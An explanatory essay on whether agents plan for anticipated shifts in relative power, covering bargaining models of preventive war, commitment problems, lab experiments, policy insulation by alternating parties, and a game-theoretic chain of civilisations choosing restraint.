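# Do agents plan for future shifts in relative power?

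## The question and the concepts it needs

Relative power is what one agent can secure for itself when another agent resists. It changes over time, as when an army grows or a government loses an election. Game theorists and philosophers have worked out how a rational agent should behave when it sees such a change coming, while experimenters and historians have studied how people and states actually behave. The central question for this subject is whether the theory is any guide to the actual behavior.

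A small game illustrates the question. Two players have 10 tokens to divide today and another 10 tomorrow. Each day the second player proposes a division, and the first either accepts it or fights. A fight costs each side 5 tokens and ends the bargaining. The winner takes that day's tokens and any still to come. The first player would win a fight today with probability 0.8, but both players know that this probability will fall to 0.2 tomorrow. What should the first player do today?

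The first player might attack. Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. If it waits, a fight tomorrow will be worth 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3, so its rival can keep all of tomorrow's tokens and the first player will have to accept. Even if the rival hands over all 10 of today's tokens, the first player gets one token less than it expects from fighting. Political scientists call such an attack preventive because it is meant to avoid an unfavourable shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy attack that looks imminent by striking first.

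It might instead lock in its gains. Suppose it can pay 2 tokens today to put 5 of tomorrow's tokens permanently out of its rival's reach. An offer of 8 today is then worth as much as a fight (8 − 2 + 5 = 11), and the peace can hold. Similarly, an outgoing government may write its policy into a form that its successor will find hard to repeal. This is called insulation, and the government usually has to give something up to get it, too.

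Or it might take less than its present power allows, perhaps 6 tokens today, and hope to get 6 more tomorrow, when the rival will be stronger. That would give it 12 tokens in total, which is better than attacking. The rival would also do better, getting 8 tokens instead of the −1 it can expect from a fight today. But tomorrow the rival will have no selfish reason to hand over the 6 tokens. Both players would sign a contract for this division if a court could enforce it, but there is no such court. This is a commitment problem, in which an agreement that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can bind it now.

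A player could choose either attack or restraint after thinking carefully about the future. If it ignores the future, it counts only today's 10 tokens, values a fight at 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3, and accepts any offer of 3 or more.

### The terms

Relative power in this game is a single number, the chance of winning. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the same measure for states in the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred. A power shift is a change in relative power over time, here from 0.8 to 0.2. This shift is anticipated because the players know of it beforehand. The first player is the declining side, and its rival is the rising side.

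The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, ten tokens tomorrow are worth nine today. δ can represent impatience or the chance that tomorrow comes, and the algebra is the same for both. The sums above used δ = 1. With δ included, attacking today is worth 0.8 × (10 + 10δ) − 5, which is 3 + 8δ. A player offered all 10 of today's tokens should therefore attack if its δ is above 0.875 and take the tokens if it is below.

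A player with δ = 0 gives no weight to future payoffs. This differs from limited foresight, where an agent looks only a few moves ahead and treats later moves crudely or not at all, even though it may care a great deal about the future.

When δ is close to 1, future dealings matter a lot in present decisions, and game theorists say that the shadow of the future is long. Receiving 10 tokens a day forever is worth 10/(1 − δ) tokens today, which is 100 tokens at δ = 0.9 and 20 at δ = 0.5. In the game above, the patient player attacks, although readers who know the phrase probably associate a long shadow with cooperation, since a player who cheats then has more to lose.

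Backward induction means solving a game from its last move back to its first. The opening example did this by first working out the value of a fight tomorrow and then using it to decide what to do today.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Including those points rules out empty threats. For example, the declining player might threaten to fight tomorrow unless it gets 5 tokens. But fighting tomorrow would lose it 3 tokens on average, so it would back down, and the threat can't be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

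A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other side can hold it to. For the declining player, with both days ahead of it, that is 11 tokens, because it can always fight. From tomorrow on it is 0, because it can always accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, measures power this way in general, for parliaments as well as armies. An actor's power at any moment is the payoff it can lock in by its own action, such as war, a coup or insulating a policy, and a power shift is a change in that payoff.

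According to the folk theorem, if a game is repeated forever and the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff can arise in equilibrium. Players don't deviate because they would lose more from later punishment than they would gain immediately. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that for two players this holds even under subgame perfection, where punishing must also be in the punisher's interest.

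That allows a very wide range of behaviour, from generous to grasping, so rational agents may or may not show restraint. The theorem also concerns a game that stays the same from round to round, whereas shifts in power change the game. And it relies on victims surviving to retaliate. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot keep them honest, however much they value the future, because the one who trusts wrongly dies and cannot retaliate.

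### From what agents should do to what they do

Nearly everything so far is normative, meaning that it concerns what a rational agent should do, given its aims and beliefs. What agents actually do is a descriptive question, which we answer by observing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* likewise separates the question of whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from the question of whether the theory can predict human behaviour.

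We need a further premise to get from the claim that agents ought to look ahead to the prediction that they will. For example, "A rational state in decline would attack, so declining states will attack" assumes that states are rational in the required sense. That sense is demanding, since the player in the opening example had to solve tomorrow's bargaining before today's and assume that its rival would do the same. Real agents might come close anyway, because the stakes can be high and people learn from experience, but we need separate evidence that they do.

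The prisoner's dilemma shows why predictions from backward induction need caution. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If they play a fixed, known number of times, no later round can reward cooperation in the last one, so both defect there. Cooperation in the round before then can't be rewarded either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, gives defection in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin note this result but add that anecdote and experiment both point to cooperation when the number of rounds is large.

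Theorists answer that a selfish player may cooperate for a long time to protect a useful reputation if each player sees a small chance that the other is not quite rational. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist who chooses the right kind of irrationality can get approximately any of the folk theorem's outcomes from a long but finite game, even if the probability of that irrationality is arbitrarily small. This makes the theory hard to test, because if nearly any pattern of play fits some rational equilibrium, a good fit is weak evidence that the players reasoned their way to it.

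### One act, several causes

Watching an attack also does not reveal whether the attacker planned ahead. The attacker may have acted from foresight. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival ever to invade. But an attacker may also simply fear being hit first, which does not require looking far ahead. *War or Peace* (2017), a study of a two-person game of pre-emptive strikes between members of rival great powers, found that the strikes were mainly defensive.

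Fairness is another possible reason for fighting. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing play a two-stage game much like the one above, in which the declining player's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of attack could not be a motive. In 11.0% of the cases that reached the second and last stage, the declining player fought in that stage, when there was no future left to plan for. Fighting then put both stages' tokens back in play and was worth 1 token on average, while the rivals' offers always totalled at least 3. These players gave up tokens to reject a division, probably because they thought it unfair.

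Habit can also produce attacks. Each student played 20 rounds, and declining players rejected low first-stage offers more often as the rounds went on. They may have been working out the game, or they may just have been reacting to bad results from accepting earlier offers.

Concessions are no easier to interpret. A strong player who takes less than it could may be buying goodwill for when it is weak, but it may also fear retaliation now, think an even split is right, or always split evenly. Weak players also concede, and the threat of an immediate fight may explain their offers better than generosity does. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, rising players offered an average of 8.3 of the 10 tokens in the first stage, when their opponent could fight with the odds four to one in its favour. They offered 0.47 in the second stage, when the odds were reversed.

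### A test for planning

An agent counts as planning for shifts in power only if its behaviour today varies with expected future power while present power and present stakes stay fixed.

If tomorrow's probability of winning in the opening game is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the first player can count on 3 tokens tomorrow, the value of a fight on that day. An offer of 8 today is then enough to match the 11 it expects from fighting at once. If it is offered 9 today, a planner accepts when its power will last and fights when its power is about to decline, while a player who considers only today accepts in both versions. Fear of an immediate attack and a taste for fair splits today are the same in both versions, so they cannot produce this difference. Learning can, because over many rounds a subject may notice that accepting earns fewer tokens in one version than in the other without ever looking ahead.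 Early rounds are therefore better evidence of planning than late ones.

Real experiments seldom meet this standard exactly, but Abbink and colleagues come close in one comparison. In their baseline, the rising player could announce its second-stage offer and later change it. In another version, the computer carried out the announced offer automatically. The present odds, the tokens and the cost of fighting were the same in both. Declining players fought in the first stage in 56.6% of cases in the baseline and 44.3% when the offer was automatic. The versions differ in how the rising player can use its future power and not in the power itself, but that difference does lie in the future.

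The result is also a little stronger than the gap suggests. Rising players who could bind themselves spread their offers over both stages, and they handed over all 10 first-stage tokens in only 24.1% of cases, against 54.3% in the baseline. If the players receiving these offers had looked only at the present, they would have fought more often, but they fought less. However, the second offer was guaranteed and shown on the screen, so they could add it to the first without forecasting anything.

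Another comparison in the same experiment fails the test because it changes present power along with the size of the shift. Lowering the declining player's first-stage chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the value of fighting from 11 tokens to 9, which makes a satisfactory offer possible. Standard theory predicts fighting in every case at 0.8 and in none at 0.7. The observed rates of fighting were 56.6% and 41.0%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but a player who ignores the future also has less reason to fight at 0.7 than at 0.8.

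Players who plan ahead and players who don't sometimes make the same moves. In the *War and Peace* experiment (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 swap over 21 periods, and a selfish player who uses backward induction makes the same choice in each period as if that period were the only one. It is also hard to hold the stakes constant. In *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, Dong and Huang (2026) registered an experiment in which closer economic ties speed up the power shift but also enlarge the total that the players divide, so either the faster shift or the larger total could explain a change in behaviour.

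A null result also needs careful interpretation, because thinking ahead can push one player toward attack and another toward restraint. In a group that contains both, the average behavior may stay the same even when the future balance of power changes.

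## Models in which expected decline leads to fighting now

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division ought to suit both of them better than a fight. Fearon illustrates this with two states that can divide $100 between them. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. Changing the odds moves this range of splits but doesn't remove it. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth $70 to it and −$10 to its rival. Both then prefer any split that gives the stronger state more than $70 to war, even one that leaves the weaker state nothing.

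If state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the costs of war to A and B are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share of the prize lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range exists because war is costly. Fearon's proof assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither state likes gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the prize finely.

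An explanation of a war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from agreeing on a split inside the range, not just that each expected to gain more than it lost. Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is private information that a state has reason to hide or distort. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army would fight. But Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan, and Russia had no reason to believe mere boasts. The other answer is the commitment problem, in which the two sides cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Expected decline can create this problem. Fearon allows a third possibility, a prize that nobody can divide, but Powell showed that even then there are agreements both sides prefer to war, and that the difficulty is again that they cannot bind themselves to keep them.

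Powell also argued that private information explains less than many political scientists had supposed. In a one-off negotiation with complete information, a state always does better to satisfy a dissatisfied rival than to fight it, however much it must concede, because the state that makes the offer keeps whatever the war would have destroyed. By this logic, Britain should have become more willing to satisfy Hitler as it learned what he wanted, but it became less willing. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish for land in the east: "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information, because each side is unlikely to stay ignorant for years of what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

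### Fearon's model of preventive war

Fearon models decline as a change in the odds of winning a war. In each period, state A makes a demand, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A would win with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability p₂ in every later one.

From the second period on, A demands as much as B will tolerate, and B can foresee this. The most that A can do to keep B peaceful in the first period is to let it have the whole of that period's prize. B still attacks if

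δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

At every point in this game, there is a permanent division that both states would prefer to war. But A cannot commit to keeping that division after it becomes strong. B also cannot commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms. If it could, its bargaining position would not decline, and it would have no reason to attack in the first period.

Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. But the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have had strong reason to push and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon doesn't claim that this logic alone produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands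 on Serbia, and fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

### Powell's condition, step by step

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derives a similar result from a model in his 1999 book. Two states share a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period, so the entire flow, discounted by a factor of δ per period, is worth 1/(1 − δ). The rising side would win a war today with probability p and next period with probability p + Δ. The winner gets the entire flow permanently. Fighting costs the declining side d and the rising side r per period.

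If the declining side fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p, and its expected payoff is (1 − p − d)/(1 − δ).

If the declining side waits, it gets at most 1 today, the whole of the current flow. From tomorrow the rising side can get (p + Δ − r)/(1 − δ) by fighting, so it won't accept less. The declining side's future is therefore worth at most the remainder, [1 − (p + Δ − r)]/(1 − δ), which it discounts by δ because that future starts one period later.

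The declining side is sure to fight if the value of fighting exceeds the most that waiting can bring:

(1 − p − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ − r)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling leaves

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

The left side is what the declining side loses by letting the shift happen. The right side is everything that can offset that loss if there is no war. The term (1 − δ)p reflects the rising side's share of today's flow, which it can hand over at once. The term d is the cost the declining side avoids by not fighting. The rising side's cost r also helps to keep the peace, because the more a war tomorrow would cost the rising side, the less it can demand then.

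The table shows three cases in which the rising side now has a 0.3 chance of winning and each side's cost of fighting is 0.05.

| Shift per period (Δ) | Discount factor (δ) | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can bring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.45 | Condition fails |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 6.50 | 5.05 | Declining side fights |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 13.00 | 14.30 | Condition fails |

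With Δ = 0.3, the condition holds only when δ is above about 0.64, so patience leads to war. Today's flow is a large part of what an impatient state cares about, so the rising side can keep it from fighting with one generous concession. A patient state gives that concession little weight compared with a long future on worse terms.

With Δ = 0.05 and d + r = 0.10, no amount of patience is enough to satisfy the condition for fighting now. As δ approaches 1, the condition reduces to Δ > d + r, which means the chance of victory must shift by more in one period than the two sides together would lose per period by fighting.

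Powell's condition is sufficient for fighting but not necessary. Its derivation assumes that the declining side gets everything saved by avoiding war, but in real bargaining it may get less. In Fearon's game the rising side makes all the demands, so it keeps those savings from the second period on. With the same probabilities and per-period cost to the declining side, Fearon's inequality holds once δ passes about 0.54, so at δ = 0.6 the declining side in his game attacks even though Powell's condition fails. For that game, in which power jumps only once, the inequality is both necessary and sufficient for fighting. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) proved the equivalent result that a peaceful equilibrium without waste exists if and only if the declining side's cost of war is high enough.

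### Power in general

Powell restates this argument for a stochastic game, in which chance and the players' actions can change the situation from one period to the next. Power is again a side's minmax payoff, counted from the current period on. The bargaining surplus is the total minus both sides' minmax payoffs. If the expected rise in one side's minmax payoff by the next period, after discounting, is larger than the surplus, the two sides cannot reach an efficient outcome. If this happens at some point on every efficient path, every equilibrium is inefficient.

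The table's second case, in which the total is worth 10, shows why. By fighting now, the declining side can secure 6.5 and the rising side 2.5, which leaves a surplus of 1. By the next period, the rising side will be able to secure 5.5, which is worth 4.95 today, or 2.45 more than it can secure by fighting now. The declining side's 6.5 and the rising side's 4.95 add up to 11.45, which exceeds the 10 available.

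Powell's result applies to every equilibrium, so the players have no efficient one to settle on. Many games have both wasteful and efficient equilibria, and in those games pointing to a wasteful one explains little, because we would still have to ask why the players didn't settle on something better. We can't tell from Powell's result which form the waste will take. It might be a war, or it might be a political party spending resources to insulate its policies before it leaves office, as in a model by Rui de Figueiredo that Powell also covers.

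Powell uses the same reasoning to explain the coups in a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control of a state. Economic conditions in each period are either normal or bad, as in a severe recession. When the poor are in power, they set the tax rate, and the rich either accept it or stage a coup, which destroys part of that period's income. A coup is worthwhile for the rich only in bad periods, when it destroys less income.

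In bad times, the poor would offer low taxes to prevent a coup. But they can't set taxes below zero, so what they can give the rich in one period may not be enough. They would then have to promise low taxes for several periods. The rich don't believe this promise, because normal times will probably return in the next period, when the rich can no longer threaten a coup and the poor will want to raise taxes again. So the rich stage a coup while they can. When the rich hold power and bad times make a revolution attractive, they give the poor the vote for much the same reason, so under some conditions the country alternates between democracy and dictatorship.

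Acemoglu and Robinson considered only strategies that depend on current conditions. Powell let the players also respond to past behavior, so the rich could punish the poor severely for breaking a promise. That makes the promise more believable and coups harder to explain, but coups can still happen if the shift in power is so large that even the worst available punishment would not make the poor keep their promise.

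Fearon's model of secessionist civil war, which Powell also sets out, has a similar structure. A government is usually strong and occasionally weak. When it is strong, the rebels have to accept whatever share of regional control it offers. When it is weak, they can accept or fight, and a fight may end in defeat, secession or a stalemate that continues into the next period. Winning would give the rebels permanent control of the region, so fighting is typically worth more to them than full control for one period, which is the most the government can hand over at a time. The government can only promise the rest, and it will probably be strong again by the next period, when it will gain by breaking its promise. The rebels therefore fight while the government is briefly weak, even though both sides know the odds and would prefer a settlement that held.

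The elite and the rebels are strong by luck and expect to lose that strength, whereas Germany in 1914 was in steady decline. The theory applies equally to both cases, because the incentive to act now depends on how much less the agent can expect to secure next period if it does nothing.

Powell's condition also shows why the folk theorem in the previous section gives a more hopeful result. In an unchanging repeated game, each side's minmax payoff is the same tomorrow as today. Discounting makes tomorrow's payoff worth slightly less, so the expected rise in power is zero or negative. The surplus can't be negative, because the total must cover what both sides can secure for themselves. The condition therefore never holds, and sufficiently patient players always have an efficient equilibrium.

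In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell extends the argument to shifts in power that the two sides bring about themselves. When striking first is a great advantage, a state that holds back suddenly shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Fearon had already shown that this eliminates the bargaining range when a state's chance of winning if it attacks exceeds its chance if it defends by more than the combined costs of war. This closely resembles Powell's condition for very patient states. Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had clearly wished to avoid.

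### Are real shifts large enough?

A shift from 0.3 to 0.6 in one period is very large, and it is not clear that states experience shifts like this. Powell suggested in 1999 that when one economy outgrows another, the resulting shifts in military power are too small to explain war in this way, though he added that it is extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for so simple a model. He finds rapid shifts most plausible in legislatures, where a party that loses an election loses the powers of the majority all at once, and he thinks the direct evidence is also strongest there.

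Krainin (2015) responds to the doubt about growth by deriving a different sufficient condition for preventive war and finding that fairly slow shifts in power can also cause it if they persist. This connects the bargaining models to power transition theory, an older tradition that focuses on long-run differences in national growth.

Extending Powell's accounting over several periods shows that even a slow shift in power can lead to fighting. An example is the table's third case, with δ = 0.95 and the rising side gaining 0.05 in each of six periods, so that its chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and stays there. Fighting now is worth 13 to the declining side. Even if the rising side hands over the entire flow for those six periods, it will then insist on at least 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 of the flow forever, which leaves the declining side with at most 11.9 in today's terms. The declining side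 would therefore reject any peaceful path, although Powell's one-period condition is not met in any period.

In this example, a declining state that looks only one period ahead sees a loss of 0.05, less than the combined cost of fighting, and concludes that it can wait. Even if it looks three periods ahead and assumes that power stays constant after that, it finds that peace could bring as much as 13.1, slightly more than war. It has to look four periods ahead to see that peace would bring less than war. Slow decline may therefore give a state a good reason to attack that only an unusually far-sighted government would notice.

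In this example the declining side attacks at once, because taking all of today's flow and then attacking next period would bring it only 12.4. Krainin found that war can also come after a delay. If so, a decade without war after a shift begins doesn't show that the declining side failed to plan for the shift.

Wars between well-informed states may also have causes other than a shift in power. Powell describes a case in which the balance of power does not change, but maintaining the forces needed to deter an attack costs more in the long run than trying to remove the threat. A government in that position may attack for good forward-looking reasons without expecting to decline.

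### Why not bargain over power itself?

If a rising state knows that its growth will provoke an attack, it could offer to grow less. Fearon mentioned this possibility in passing, and Chadefaux (2011) modelled it in *Bargaining over power*. In the model, two states bargain over territory for two periods and can also trade the military resources that determine who would win a war. Chadefaux proved that war never occurs in any subgame perfect equilibrium of this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

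In the two-day token game from the previous section, the declining player needed 11 tokens to stay peaceful, and its rival could offer only 10. Suppose the rival gives up enough weapons today that the declining player's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.6 instead of to 0.2. A fight tomorrow is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player, so the rival has to leave it that much. Ten tokens today and one tomorrow make 11, so peace is possible. The rival ends up with 9 tokens, whereas it would expect to lose 1 by fighting. It has made itself too weak to take more, so the deal doesn't depend on a promise to be generous.

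Chadefaux argues that states have often negotiated to limit or offset shifts in power. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose fleet was about to overtake Britain's, agreed to limits that involved scrapping finished and half-built ships. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria around 1770, the powers restored the balance by giving Austria a piece of Poland. He adds that many shifts never happen because states foresee the reaction and hold back without negotiating. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test, because both arms treaties and their absence in quiet periods count as evidence for it.

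The theorem implies that if a shift in power led to war, something must have stopped the rising side from trading the shift away. Some kinds of strength, such as morale or technical knowledge, are hard to hand over, though Chadefaux thinks a state can usually make up for this by giving up more equipment. Other kinds can't be divided into small pieces. A country can't give up half of its first nuclear weapon, and if it gives up the whole weapon, it may become the side with reason to fear decline.

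A more serious difficulty is that wealth is both a source of power and something that states want for its own sake. China, to use Chadefaux's example, might not be willing to grow more slowly to reassure its neighbours. Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that war need not follow even when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, provided that the two sides discount the future equally. Chadefaux showed that war can follow when the declining state is patient and the rising state is much less so. The declining state will demand large concessions today in order to stay strong tomorrow, and the rising state will refuse because most of what it would gain is later peace. Nobody can observe a government's discount factor directly, and Chadefaux warns against guessing it from the type of regime.

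A rising state could also make war less attractive by limiting what the winner would gain. In Liu and Wen's model, a rising country can remove a trade barrier at no cost, enlarging the market it shares with the other country. It may do better to keep the barrier, because a war would make the barrier permanent and leave the winner with a smaller market. Both sides give up the larger market, but they may prefer this peace to fighting. Liu and Wen apply the model to the United States and China, whose trade grew quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and who began a trade war in 2018. This history fits the model, but Liu and Wen built the model with it in mind, so the case illustrates the model without testing it.

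### Concessions that set a precedent

Giving something up can weaken an agent even when no weapons or land change hands, because the other side will expect the same again. Pei (2025) studies this self-inflicted decline in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Two players divide one unit of a good in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit publicly to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, the good is lost for that period. If both stay flexible, they repeat their most recent division. Each additional bit of the good is worth less to a player than the one before, so an equal split gives them the greatest total benefit.

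Fear of setting a bad precedent can reduce conflict, though one might expect it to make both players stubborn. When past divisions set precedents for later ones, patient players with low costs of commitment have an equilibrium in which both demand exactly half in almost every period and lose almost nothing to conflict. A player that stays flexible risks letting its rival take the whole good and establish that as the new norm, after which the flexible player can expect almost nothing. A player that demands everything will almost always face a rival committed to half, and get nothing that period. In a version where past divisions have no effect on later ones, any player that commits itself demands everything, and the outcome is never close to efficient in the equilibria that Pei considers, where behaviour depends only on the current status quo.

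Pei proved only that such equilibria exist, and the same game has others in which the players waste a lot. Patience makes a fair peace possible in Pei's game but leads to war in Powell's model. The results differ because a fight achieves less in Pei's game. A clash there destroys one period's good and leaves the old precedent standing, so a player cannot use it to make a temporary advantage permanent. In the models of preventive war, a single victory settles the division permanently, so it is worth fighting before the odds get worse.

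## Models in which expected decline leads to restraint

An election settles much less than a victory in war, because the losing party may win the next election and can then treat its rival as its rival treated it. When power keeps changing hands like this, a party that expects to lose it may have reason to show restraint.

### Two parties that take turns in office

In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), de Figueiredo models two parties, A and B, that compete for office forever. In each period, A governs with probability γ and B with probability 1 − γ. The governing party enacts its own policy and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A party's payoff in each period is 1 if only its own policy stands, 0 if only its rival's does, and β if both do.

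Suppose each party leaves the other's policy alone until the other breaks this truce, and from then on overturns it at every opportunity. If A holds back, it earns β in every period, which is worth β/(1 − δ). If A overturns B's policy, it earns 1 now, and from then on it earns 1 only when it happens to govern, which is worth 1 + δγ/(1 − δ) in all. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that A holds back if

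β > 1 − δ + δγ.

For B, the chance of governing is 1 − γ, so the condition becomes β > 1 − δγ. As δ approaches 1, the two conditions reduce to β > γ and β > 1 − γ, so patient parties can keep the truce if β exceeds both thresholds.

Since γ and 1 − γ can't both be below one half, β has to be above one half, so two policies side by side must be worth more in total than one alone. De Figueiredo gives several reasons they might be: policies often work better when they don't keep changing, groups may dislike risk, and two groups may care most about different programmes.

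The table shows what a party in office can expect when β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance of governing in each later period | Value of a lasting truce | Value of overturning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | Hold back |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 | Hold back, if the rival will too |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 | Overturn |

If the parties are evenly matched, the truce holds as long as δ is above 0.8. If A governs only a fifth of the time, B will break the truce however patient it is, because B averages 0.8 per period by always overturning A's policy and only 0.6 under the truce. A would accept the truce, but it can punish B only by overturning B's policy, and Powell points out that a party that rarely governs has few chances to do that.

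In all three rows, the party in office faces the same choice and the same payoffs this period. A party that ignored the future would overturn its rival's policy every time. With these numbers, the model predicts that a governing party that plans ahead will hold back only if it expects to govern less than about 56% of the time from then on. Both parties must hold back for the truce to last, so each must have between a 44% and a 56% chance of governing.

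Restraint is easier still if the parties alternate in office with certainty. The condition is then β > 1/(1 + δ), so with β = 0.6 a discount factor above 0.67 is enough. De Figueiredo explains that a party facing random elections might overturn its rival's policy and then stay in office for several periods before it faces the consequences. In Powell's model of war, by contrast, a sure and sudden loss of power makes a state attack.

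A truce is not guaranteed, because constant overturning is also an equilibrium. If each party expects the other to overturn its policy whatever it does, neither gains by holding back. The threat of punishment that supports the truce may also not be credible. Evenly matched parties average 0.5 while they punish each other and 0.6 under the truce, so after a breach both would prefer to forgive and return to the truce. A party that expects forgiveness has less reason to fear breaching it. De Figueiredo shows that similar results hold when punishment lasts a fixed number of periods and the offender cooperates while being punished.

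### When the weak party locks in its policy

De Figueiredo then lets each party insulate its policy the first time it takes office. The rival can never remove an insulated policy, but insulation multiplies all the party's gains from the policy by α, a number below 1. The gains shrink because the detailed rules and court reviews that protect an agency from later governments also make the agency clumsier.

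Suppose insulation halves a policy's value (α = 0.5), and A again governs a fifth of the time. A expects B to overturn any policy it can. With δ = 0.9, an unprotected policy is worth 2.8 to A and an insulated one is worth 3.56, so A insulates. A would do so even if insulation reduced the policy's value by 60%. B governs four-fifths of the time and wouldn't insulate even if doing so reduced the value by only a fifth.

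Both parties end up worse off than under a truce, which would give each 0.6 per period. Over the long run A averages 0.34 and B 0.48, because B now has to keep A's policy whenever B governs. B would therefore like to promise to leave A's policy alone if A doesn't insulate it. But A can insulate only in its first period in office, and after that B will gain by breaking its promise. Powell's inefficiency condition covers this case.

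B could offer a partial truce, a possibility that de Figueiredo leaves aside. For example, B might tolerate A's policy in a quarter of the periods when B governs, while A never overturns B's. B would then average 0.84 and A 0.24, slightly more than the 0.8 and 0.2 they get from constant overturning, so very patient parties could keep to this arrangement. But A still does better with insulation, which gives it 0.34, because no arrangement that B would keep gives A more than 0.30.

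De Figueiredo was responding to the political scientist Terry Moe, who had argued that uncertainty about keeping power leads groups to insulate their policies. Moe's examples were American agencies for environmental and consumer protection, created by groups that had seldom held power and could not expect to hold it for long. De Figueiredo replies that the usual winners have little reason to insulate, and that a truce is easiest to keep when elections are most uncertain, with γ near 0.5. The disagreement is partly about what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo acknowledges that if it means a high chance of losing, the model supports Moe. And if insulation has only small drawbacks, both parties will insulate even when they are evenly matched.

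De Figueiredo uses American tariffs only to illustrate the model. Republicans, who favoured high tariffs, controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats controlled both in five. Tariffs generally rose under Republicans and fell under Democrats. In 1934 the Democrats passed a law that gave the president power over tariffs, knowing that presidents of either party tended to favour freer trade than Congress did. The weaker party thus protected its policy, which the stronger party had not done. The history doesn't fit the model perfectly, since the Republican tariff act of 1909 lowered tariffs. De Figueiredo's later studies of US states come closer to testing the model.

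### A chain of ever stronger agents

The parties hold back because their rivals can return to power. An agent whose victim will never be able to retaliate needs another reason to hold back. One possible reason is that it might later meet someone stronger who knows how it has behaved.

In a simple model, civilisation B discovers a much weaker civilisation, A. B can share with A, which gives each of them 2, or take from A, which gives B 3 and A nothing. A still stronger civilisation, C, may later discover B and face the same choice, and D may later discover C. Assume that every civilisation shares with those that shared with the weak and takes from those that didn't. If the chance that B will meet a stronger civilisation is q, sharing with A is worth 2 + 2q to B over the two meetings, and taking is worth 3. Restraint is therefore at least as good for B as taking if q is at least one half. If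 B discounts the later meeting by a factor δ, δq must be at least one half.

This simple rule is not a subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose B takes from A, C punishes B by taking from it, and D then discovers C. If D looks only at how C treated B, D will take from C. C would therefore have done better to spare B, because that would have been worth 2 + 2q rather than 3. B can work this out, so C's threat to punish B is not credible. To repair the rule, D has to spare C if C took only from an offender, which means that D must know what B did as well as what C did.

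The repaired rule is only one possible equilibrium. Another is for everyone to take whatever they can, since B then loses 1 by sparing A and gets nothing back. Supporters of the argument expect agents to move to the equilibrium with restraint because nearly all of them would be better off there, but the first to move would lose. If only a fraction s of the stronger civilisations follow the rule and the rest always take, sparing A is worth 2 + 2qs. With q = 0.8, B does better by sparing A only if more than 62.5% of them follow the rule.

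Knowledge of one's own rank is a more serious threat to restraint. If the strongest civilisation knows that it is the strongest, it has nobody to fear and will take from the others. The second strongest then expects to lose everything to it however well it behaves, so it takes too, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker civilisation in turn. This is the backward induction that destroys cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length.

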